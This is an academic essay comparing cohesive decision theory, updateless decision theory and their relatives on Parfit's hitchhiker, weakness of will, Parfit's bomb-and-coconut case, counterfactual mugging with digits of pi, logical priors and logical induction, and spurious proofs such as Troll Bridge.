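*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares the hitchhiker with ordinary Newcomb. In both cases, the agent's disposition influences her choice and the prediction. The only significant difference it finds is that the hitchhiker sees the driver's prediction before making her final choice.

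Transparent Newcomb shares that feature, but there the agent has a choice both when the million is present and when it is absent, so she had four plans to compare. The hitchhiker has only two, because a driver who expects no payment leaves her behind and she never reaches the later choice. She therefore never faces a situation like that of an agent whose plan requires her to take only the empty box.

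If she initially thought she was equally likely to pay or refuse, her arrival should also make her 99% confident that she will pay. An ordinary evidential agent would still refuse. Refusing would be evidence that the driver had made a mistake, but that wouldn't be bad news for her, because the mistake would have saved her life.

If the driver were infallible, the hitchhiker's credence in town that she will refuse to pay would be 0, and the evidential expected utility of refusing would be undefined, even though she could physically walk past the cash machine. Cohesive theory and UDT avoid this problem because they compare the plans from before the ride, when refusing is worth 0 and paying is worth 999,000.

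### A plan she may not follow

The cases so far assume that an agent who plans to pay will pay. Meacham's alcoholic, who expects to drink if she goes to her local bar, shows why this assumption matters. In the earlier example, a sober evening at the bar was worth 10 to her, an evening at home 5 and a relapse −50, and she had an 80% chance of relapsing if she went. Cohesive theory still recommends going to the bar, although the expected value of going is −38.

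Meacham uses her case to show that, under ordinary evidential theory, she should stay at home even though the strategy of going and not drinking ranks above the strategy of staying in. He explains that the advice allows for the chance that she will deviate, while the ranking depends only on how good it would be to adhere. He therefore leaves people like her out of his test of whether a rule recommends itself. That seems fair for the test, but cohesive theory bases its advice on the ranking, so its advice to her is bad if she is likely to drink.

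UDT's advice depends on whether we count the weakness as part of her algorithm or part of her environment. Suppose it is part of her environment, so that her algorithm returns "don't drink" but her hand reaches for the glass anyway 80% of the time. The world programs then include this chance of relapse, so going is worth −38 and she stays at home. She should go only if the chance of a relapse is below 1 in 12.

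Now suppose the weakness is in the algorithm, and she is 80% confident that her code returns "drink" on the input "at the bar". Strictly speaking, she isn't running UDT1.1, because UDT1.1 always returns what the best policy assigns. But if she uses its formula at home to decide whether to go out, she calculates what would happen if she implemented the *whole* policy, so she goes.

UDT1, the earlier version, has her stay at home. Its formula evaluates only what would happen if she returned "go" on the input "at home", and it can use what she knows about the rest of her code. UDT1's uncertainty about its other outputs left the numbered copies with nothing, but here it protects her.

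It is hard to say whether a person's craving is part of how she decides or an obstacle to carrying out her decision. A similar question arises in cohesive theory about which acts are available. If she can't refrain from drinking once she is at the bar, no strategy can include refraining there, so she should stay at home.

Meacham's second formula uses current utilities, so it has a different problem when her desires change. At home, she wants to stay sober, so the best strategy is to go and not drink. At the bar, she may want a drink more than anything, and then the best strategy by her new utilities is to drink. She would follow the rule both times and still relapse.

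The hitchhiker may have similar doubts. Suppose there is a 40% chance that she will lose her nerve at the cash machine, and the driver can tell with the usual 99% accuracy whether she would. If we treat this weakness as part of the environment, the plan to pay is worth 0.6 × 989,010 + 0.4 × 10,000 = 597,406. This is much less than before but still far more than 10,000, so she should try to pay. She has no safe alternative like an evening at home, so her doubts don't change the verdict.

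Suppose that before the driver reads her, she can call a helicopter that is certain to rescue her for $200,000, but the driver will leave if she does. Calling the helicopter is worth 800,000, so she should call it if the weakness belongs to the environment and its probability is above about 19%. UDT1 recommends the same if the weakness is in her algorithm. Under cohesive theory and the UDT1.1 formula, the ride is still worth 989,010, so she should wait for the driver, which leaves her with about a 40% chance of dying in the desert. Accepting a theory that she won't act on doesn't help her, because the driver responds to what she would really do.

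### A good disposition and a rational act

Even if she is certain to pay, paying may not be rational. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) argues against David Gauthier's view that acts are rational if they result from a disposition that makes one's life go best. He thinks that having the disposition is enough to gain its benefits, and that the acts it produces that leave one worse off are "unwelcome side-effects". This supports his earlier verdict that it can be rational for the hitchhiker to make herself trustworthy but irrational for her to pay.

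Parfit develops the point with the example of a man on a desert island whose neighbor has a bomb. To avoid becoming the neighbor's slave, the man acquires a disposition to ignore threats, which the neighbor can see. Then, in a momentary lapse, the neighbor threatens to blow them both up unless the man hands over a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational for the man to refuse and die. He later held that refusing is rational only if the man still has reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit replies that the disposition might have saved the man's life years ago, but that this gives him no reason to die by acting on it now.

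Parfit thinks Gauthier would have to retreat further and say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it still benefits the agent. But then the hitchhiker need not pay, because her disposition stopped being useful when she reached the city.

Cohesive theory and UDT can answer some of this, because they don't approve of everything a useful disposition leads to. Parfit describes a man who responds to a robber by taking a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Gauthier replied that the man's crazy acts are rational because they convince the robber. Parfit then supposed that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does, so the crazy acts do only harm. On Gauthier's view, they are still rational. But the best plan is to take the drug and then do as little damage as possible, so cohesive theory agrees with Parfit that the crazy acts are irrational. Paying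 the driver is different, because the ride depends on whether the hitchhiker *would* pay.

This answer doesn't help with the coconut, since the neighbor does respond to what the man would do. Suppose the man values freedom at 100, slavery at 10 and death at 0. Suppose also that the neighbor always threatens people who would give in, but has only a 1% chance of threatening someone who would ignore the threat. A plan to ignore threats is then worth 99, and a plan to give in is worth 10. Judged by the prior, the man should therefore keep the coconut even if he is threatened and will die for it.

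Under Gauthier's own criteria, as MacIntosh (2022) lists them, an agent should not carry out an intention when she expects to end up worse off than if she had never formed it. The man may therefore give up the coconut if he would rather be a slave than dead. The hitchhiker may still pay, because without the intention she would probably have died in the desert. In counterfactual mugging, however, an agent who intended to pay and does so after tails is $100 worse off than if she had never formed the intention. Gauthier's limit therefore allows paying the driver but rules out paying the mugger. Cohesive theory and UDT have no such limit, because they also count the outcomes that didn't occur.

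The hitchhiker's promise may make paying seem more rational than it is. Levy's *On the Rationalist*, which discusses the toxin puzzle, denies that a rational intention makes the intended act rational, and points out that forming an intention is not making oneself a promise one must honor. The hitchhiker did make a promise to the driver, and this may give the hitchhiker a moral reason to pay without making payment good for her.

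In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests building agents who care about other people instead of changing their decision theory. A causal agent will pay if she would rather lose $1,000 than cheat her rescuer, and the driver can see that she will. Many real people would probably be rescued for this reason. But giving the hitchhiker this preference changes the case, much as giving Eve the option to bind herself did, and it leaves open what a hitchhiker who cares only about her life and her money should do.

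The best reply to Parfit starts with a hitchhiker who thinks refusing to pay is rational and always does what she thinks is rational. She isn't disposed to pay, and the driver will see that. To get the ride, she has to change her view of what is rational or become someone who doesn't always act on it. Parfit allows that this might take drugs or hypnosis. A follower of cohesive theory or UDT needs neither, because she already thinks paying is rational. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein find a similar split in a case where someone has released a virus and demands money. Under causal theory, the victim should pay, but a designer should build agents that refuse. They argue that a theory that picks the best policy better captures what we mean by the best available action.

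Parfit would answer that a belief can be useful and false. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality, and accepted that the rewards would not make those beliefs true. Parfit can therefore accept that the reply gives the hitchhiker an excellent reason to adopt cohesive theory or UDT while she is still in the desert, and still deny that she has a reason to pay when she arrives. Schwarz similarly holds that agents who have bound themselves to take one box carry out their plan blindly and no longer decide anything at that point.

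## Uncertainty about logic and mathematics

In the cases so far, the agent was uncertain about things she could not have settled by thinking, such as how a coin had landed. She may also be uncertain about what follows from things she already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose program we know. If its output depends on a coin toss we didn't see, we have to look at the coin to know the output. If it prints whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, we could work out the output ourselves, but most of us haven't.

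### Why Meacham's agents know every digit of pi

Meacham assumes that an agent's credences form a probability function over "a space of possibilities". Normally each possibility is a complete and consistent way things might be. A mathematical truth holds in all of them, and the agent's credences in them add up to 1, so her credence in that truth must be 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues reach the same result from another law of probability, under which a claim is never more probable than anything it implies. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is. So an agent who obeys the law must be at least as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

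As defined, Meacham's agents have no logical uncertainty. This makes little difference in the earlier cases, where the predictor's 1% error rate can be due to chance. It matters more if the agent has read the predictor's program and knows her own. She is then certain whether the two programs always give the same output, even if the shortest proof would take centuries to write down.

By contrast, Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* assumes that an algorithm *S* is not logically omniscient, so it can't be sure of the consequences of its own output. For example, a world program might contain a subroutine *S′* that looks nothing like *S* but always returns the same result. *S* has to use its "mathematical intuition" to estimate how likely this is.

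Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs *S′*. The intuition assigns a 60% probability to *S′* being equivalent to *S* and a 40% probability to the prediction being an unrelated fair coin toss. Taking one box is then worth 0.6 × 1,000,000 + 0.4 × 500,000 = 800,000, and taking both is worth 0.4 × 500,000 + 1,000 = 201,000. One of Meacham's agents would have to assign the equivalence a probability of either 0 or 100%.

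Dai called it an open problem how an agent should arrive at such probabilities. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* still lists two parts of the problem as unsolved: how to be updateless about logic, and how to define what would follow if an algorithm returned a given output.

### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Counterfactual mugging shows how much can depend on this.

**Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi.** The predictor works out the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If it is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor gives her $10,000 only if she would have paid had it been even. The digit is 8, so the predictor asks for the $100.

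If the agent evaluates her plan using a prior that gives each parity a probability of one half, paying is worth 4,950 and refusing is worth 0, as with a fair coin, so she should pay. If her ur-prior assigns probability 1 to the digit being even, paying is worth −100 and she should refuse. So a UDT agent who starts out ignorant of the digit pays, while an evidential cohesive agent who is logically omniscient refuses, although neither updates on anything the predictor tells her.

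If the predictor uses the next digit, which is 5, the omniscient agent is certain from the start that nobody will ask her for money, so a plan to pay if asked would cost her nothing and earn her $10,000. But Meacham's strategies assign acts to decision problems, and a decision problem includes a probability function. No probability function over consistent possibilities assigns probability 1 to 5 being even. Her strategy therefore doesn't specify what she would do if asked, and the predictor has no basis for a prediction.

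Some comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* make a similar complaint about the case itself. If the digit is odd, an agent who checks it will find that it is odd, so it is unclear what she would have done had she found it even. The predictor could tell her that the digit is even and see whether she pays, but this works only if she doesn't check. Another suggestion is that the predictor should count her as someone who pays if "the digit is even, so she pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even, so she refuses". This fails if the digit is so easy to compute that the shortest proof of each statement starts by showing that the digit is odd, since anything follows once that is combined with the assumption that it is even.

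The difficulty disappears if the predictor picks the *position* of the digit at random and asks what the agent would have done if the pick had landed on an even digit. About half of all the digits are even, so an omniscient ur-prior still gives odd and even a probability of about one half each, and both agents pay. The two theories lead to different choices only when the predictor keeps the digit fixed and supposes that mathematics were different.

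### How much mathematics should the prior contain?

The post takes its problem from Dai. In this version, the agent must choose a decision algorithm before she can calculate the digit, but she will be able to calculate it by the time she gets the offer.

An AI might have to write a program to face the predictor on its behalf. The AI can't compute the digit, but the program will be able to. All that matters is whether the program pays when the digit is even. In effect, the AI is deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that would accept this bet should write a program that pays even after proving that the digit is even.

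To agree with its own earlier judgment, the AI seems to need a permanent "logical prior". It must then keep paying even when the parity has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* presents this conclusion as startling and raises the question of whether one should accept bargains that help copies of oneself in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5. With these stakes, a small error in the prior is enough to make the agent pay. If the prior gives a 1% probability to 2 + 2 not being 4, a plan to pay gains 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 in expectation and costs 0.99 × 100 = 99.

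One commenter explains why proofs are harder for UDT than observations. An agent who makes an observation only learns where she is among a fixed collection of possible worlds, so the observation can't change the value of any policy. A proof can show that some of those worlds were never possible, which changes the value of every policy that gained anything from them. The commenter thinks the agent should probably refuse to pay. Another commenter doubts that the distinction between observations and proofs is so clear, and imagines a fact locked in a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Not knowing the fact then feels just like not knowing the answer.

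*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes an attempt to keep the agent's willingness to pay without making it ignore mathematics. Its algorithm, UDT1.5, gives weight to several theories, some of which may be inconsistent. One theory might be standard arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even", and another the same arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". The algorithm chooses a program to run and returns that program's output, rather than choosing an output directly.

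In a plain bet, the agent wins $100 for naming the digit's parity correctly and loses $100 for getting it wrong. If the agent gives equal weight to the theory that the digit is even and the theory that it is odd, either guess has an expected value of $0. A program that calculates the digit and then names its parity wins $100 under both theories, so the agent runs that program. In the mugging, a program that refuses to pay whenever it finds an even digit earns nothing under either theory. A program that pays loses $100 if the digit is even and gains $10,000 if it is odd, so the agent runs the program that pays.

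So an updateless agent can use the proofs she finds. If she ignored them, she would give up $100 on every plain bet of this kind. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, where he says that for an updateless agent, learning means responding to information as her past self would have wanted, so she never has to stay ignorant. But she cannot use a proof to reconsider the plan itself, and this can lead to large losses if her prior was poor.

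The post's author replies that the agent still has to decide, from her prior, which information her acts should depend on. The game of chicken shows why this is difficult. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Say each gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4.

Suppose a driver's prior gives an 80% chance that the other will swerve. Going straight regardless has an expected value of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. If she could work out the other driver's move and respond to it, she would expect 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. But if the other driver foresees that she will respond, that driver can go straight and leave her with 1. So, given her prior, she may prefer to commit to going straight before she thinks any further. If both drivers commit to going straight, both get 0. The post concludes that what to update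 on is a "free parameter", which agents with different priors will set differently.

One commenter proposes an agent that updates on all calculations but no observations. Such an agent would pay when the predictor tosses a coin but refuse when the predictor uses a digit of pi. The commenter accepts the loss in the second case because muggings based on mathematical facts seem rare, and because the agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly.

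The loss also occurs outside muggings. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* discusses a Newcomb problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. She can simulate the predictor and find out what is in the opaque box without opening it. If she updates on the result, she is in the same position as an agent who can see whether the million is there, and she takes both boxes. The predictor can't follow her whole calculation but can learn that she ends up taking both, so it leaves the opaque box empty and she gets $1,000.

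### Judging the plan from an earlier stage of reasoning

All of these proposals need probabilities for unproved mathematical claims. The best-known method is Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction. It treats the agent's credences as prices in a market where a share in each mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A slow process proves theorems one after another. Roughly, the prices count as a logical inductor if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

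Suppose the market kept pricing "this digit is even" at 80 cents for one distant digit of pi after another. A trader could sell a share each time, pay out $1 on about half of them and make an average of 30 cents per share. To prevent this, the market has to settle on prices near 50 cents, unless there is an efficient way to predict the parity.

Garrabrant and colleagues found a computable algorithm that meets the condition. They proved that its beliefs become logically consistent in the limit and that it learns many patterns long before it can prove the individual statements. They also call it impractical, because it uses resources inefficiently and most of the guarantees hold only in the long run. The algorithm also doesn't make decisions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one way to assign such probabilities. The survey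 contrasts it with programs that cooperate only if they find a certain proof within a fixed budget, and so can't respond to a statement that is merely likely.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes a way to make decisions using logical induction. The agent runs a logical inductor briefly and uses its beliefs at that stage to choose a policy for how to use the better beliefs she gets from running it longer. When she has more computing power than the predictor, she can settle on taking one box before she works out what the box contains. If the predictor has time to follow this early choice, she gets the million.

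In the mugging, the agent pays if the digit is too hard to compute in the short run. Suppose the short run lasts one second. If the digit takes a minute to compute, her early beliefs assign probability one half to each parity, and she pays. If it takes half a second, those beliefs already include the answer, and she refuses. A shorter run would make her pay in more cases but worsen her early beliefs about everything else. The post considers this a real trade-off, because an agent who pays on easier digits has to take crazier possibilities seriously. It calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how long the short run should be.

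*Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether this is worth fixing. It considers an agent, related to the logical inductor, who has run long enough to be nearly certain of the digit. The predictor asks for $1 if the digit has one parity and gives a reward of $2 if it has the other. If the digit has the rewarded parity, the agent plans to pay if she ever sees the other parity, because that plan earns her $2 and she is nearly certain she won't have to pay. If the digit has the parity on which the predictor asks for money, she plans to refuse. She therefore collects the reward when there is one and never pays for the sake of a reward that was logically impossible.

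Whether this works depends on how the predictor imagines a different digit. The inductor's beliefs come from a huge number of traders, who compute pi in different ways, some heavily disguised. If the predictor changes only the obvious calculations, one agent may still know the true digit, leading the predictor to conclude that she would pay. The same change may fool another agent into refusing. The two agents could behave identically in reality and still get different rewards, so the post considers the problem unfair. It argues that the agent is really trying to control the predictor's computation and does not need to care about impossible worlds.

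According to the post, an agent should update on whatever the predictor holds fixed. In its example, the first of two bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second matches it 75% of the time. The predictor asks for $1 if the second bit is 0, and pays $2 if it is 1 and the agent would have paid on 0. Always paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If the predictor never imagines a different first bit, the agent should look at the first bit and pay only when it is 1, which is worth 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625. If the predictor does imagine a different first bit, the agent should choose a policy before looking.

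This gives a clear answer when the agent knows how the predictor works. Otherwise, she must again use her prior to decide how much that prior should contain.

### Plans the agent can prove she won't follow

To compare plans, an agent has to say what would happen if she followed each of them, including the ones she will reject. If she can work out in advance which plan she will follow, the others have probability 0, and probabilities conditional on them are undefined because calculating them means dividing by zero. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* notes that a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment takes exactly one act, so an accurate enough description of the agent and environment gives every other act a probability of 0.

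An ur-prior that contains nothing about the agent leaves open what she will do, so the evidential version of cohesive decision theory can still compare her strategies. But suppose she is initially certain that she follows the theory, and certain of her own initial credences and utilities. The best strategy then follows mathematically from what she knows, so if she is logically omniscient, she already knows which one it is. She gives every other strategy probability 0, which leaves their values undefined, so she can't compare them with the best one. The hitchhiker with an infallible driver could avoid a similar problem by judging her plans from before the ride, but here the problem is already present in the initial credences.

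Giving each plan a tiny probability doesn't solve the problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an agent who will take the best act only if cosmic rays have damaged her. Suppose she is choosing between $5 and $10, and the damage would cost her $20. Conditional on taking the $10, she expects to end up with 10 − 20 = −10 dollars, so she takes the $5, even though taking the $10 wouldn't cause the damage.

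One could instead treat conditional probabilities as basic, an option Meacham mentions in discussing the man who has an appointment with Death. Every plan then has a value, but the agent's other credences don't determine what that value should be. If she starts out believing that taking the $10 would leave her with nothing, she takes the $5 and never finds out that she was wrong. The causal version does better here, because imaging can evaluate a strategy of probability 0 as long as some possible world contains an agent who follows it.

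UDT faces the problem in another form. If the mathematical intuition can prove that *S* will take the $5, then "*S* takes the $10" is mathematically false. In logic, any "if" statement with a false premise is true, including "if *S* takes the $10, the payoff is 0". An algorithm that found a proof of this statement early on would take the $5, which would make the statement true.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* calls a proof spurious if it simulates the agent, establishes that she will not perform the act, and then derives an arbitrary conclusion from the assumption that she does. A natural proof traces the act's consequences. UDT1.5 samples proofs at random, with shorter ones more likely, and the hope is that natural proofs will usually be shorter. If each extra bit halves a proof's weight and the spurious proof is 10 bits longer than the natural one, the natural proof gets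 1,024/1,025 of their combined weight. But spurious proofs might be short if the agent is very easy to simulate.

The agent could also explore by occasionally choosing an act at random. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* uses a form of exploration, and its agent learns to take the $10. Its author believes that the method still fails in a case called Troll Bridge, where the agent wants to cross a bridge that is safe to cross deliberately, but a troll will blow it up if she crosses only because she is exploring.

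If she could prove that crossing would get the bridge blown up, she would cross only when exploring, and the troll would then blow it up. So if the claim is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this claim is provable, it is true" can also prove the claim itself. She eventually finds this proof and never crosses deliberately again. Choosing her policy at an earlier stage only delays this, because that stage must also get longer over time for her beliefs to improve.

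### A logically uncertain ur-prior

Meacham's formula could handle at least some logical uncertainty, because it requires only a set of possibilities, each with a weight and a utility. For a single digit, the possibilities can include worlds where the digit is even and worlds where it is odd, with a total weight of one half for each group. Paying then has a value of 4,950 under the evidential version, as it does under UDT. After the agent has proved that the digit is even, she faces a decision problem in which her credence in "even" is 1, and her best strategy assigns "pay" to that problem. On the literal reading of the causal version, she still refuses, because her payment has no effect in the worlds where the digit is odd.

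This is harder to do for the whole of mathematics. If the worlds with an odd digit also obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic, they contain contradictions, so the prior has to leave out the proofs that would expose them. A logical inductor leaves out proofs it hasn't reached, but the values it assigns at a given stage need not obey the laws of probability. For example, it could assign 0.50 to "even" and 0.52 to "odd", which sum to more than 1. The related algorithm in *Doubts about Updatelessness* gives a true probability distribution at every stage, so it suits the formula better, but someone still has to choose which stage to use.

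The definition of an ur-prior doesn't help us choose one. An agent without evidence could have done any amount of reasoning, since she can prove things about pi without knowing anything about the world. An ideal reasoner with no evidence would still know every digit of pi, and would refuse to pay. If the ur-prior is instead the agent's actual first credences, it presumably includes no settled opinion about the 10,000th digit.

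Meacham's second formula lets an agent average over these possibilities. Suppose she is unsure whether she started out giving each parity a credence of one half or started out certain that the digit was even, and let *r* be her current credence in the first. Paying is then worth 4,950*r* − 100(1 − *r*), so she should pay if *r* is above about 2%.

A shared prior of this kind would remove much of the disagreement between the evidential version and UDT. In the Newcomb problem where the predictor runs *S′*, an evidential cohesive agent could now be 60% confident that the two programs are equivalent, and she would get the same values of 800,000 and 201,000. But she could still treat her strategy as evidence about a lesion, which UDT's fixed weights rule out.

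The two theories would also describe the agent's thinking differently. When she finishes a calculation, her credences change, so on Meacham's theory she faces a new decision problem, and her strategy can assign it a different act. On Dai's theory, the input *X* is the same before and after the calculation, and a policy gives only one output for each input. UDT1.5 avoids this limit by choosing a program, which can do the calculation before it answers.
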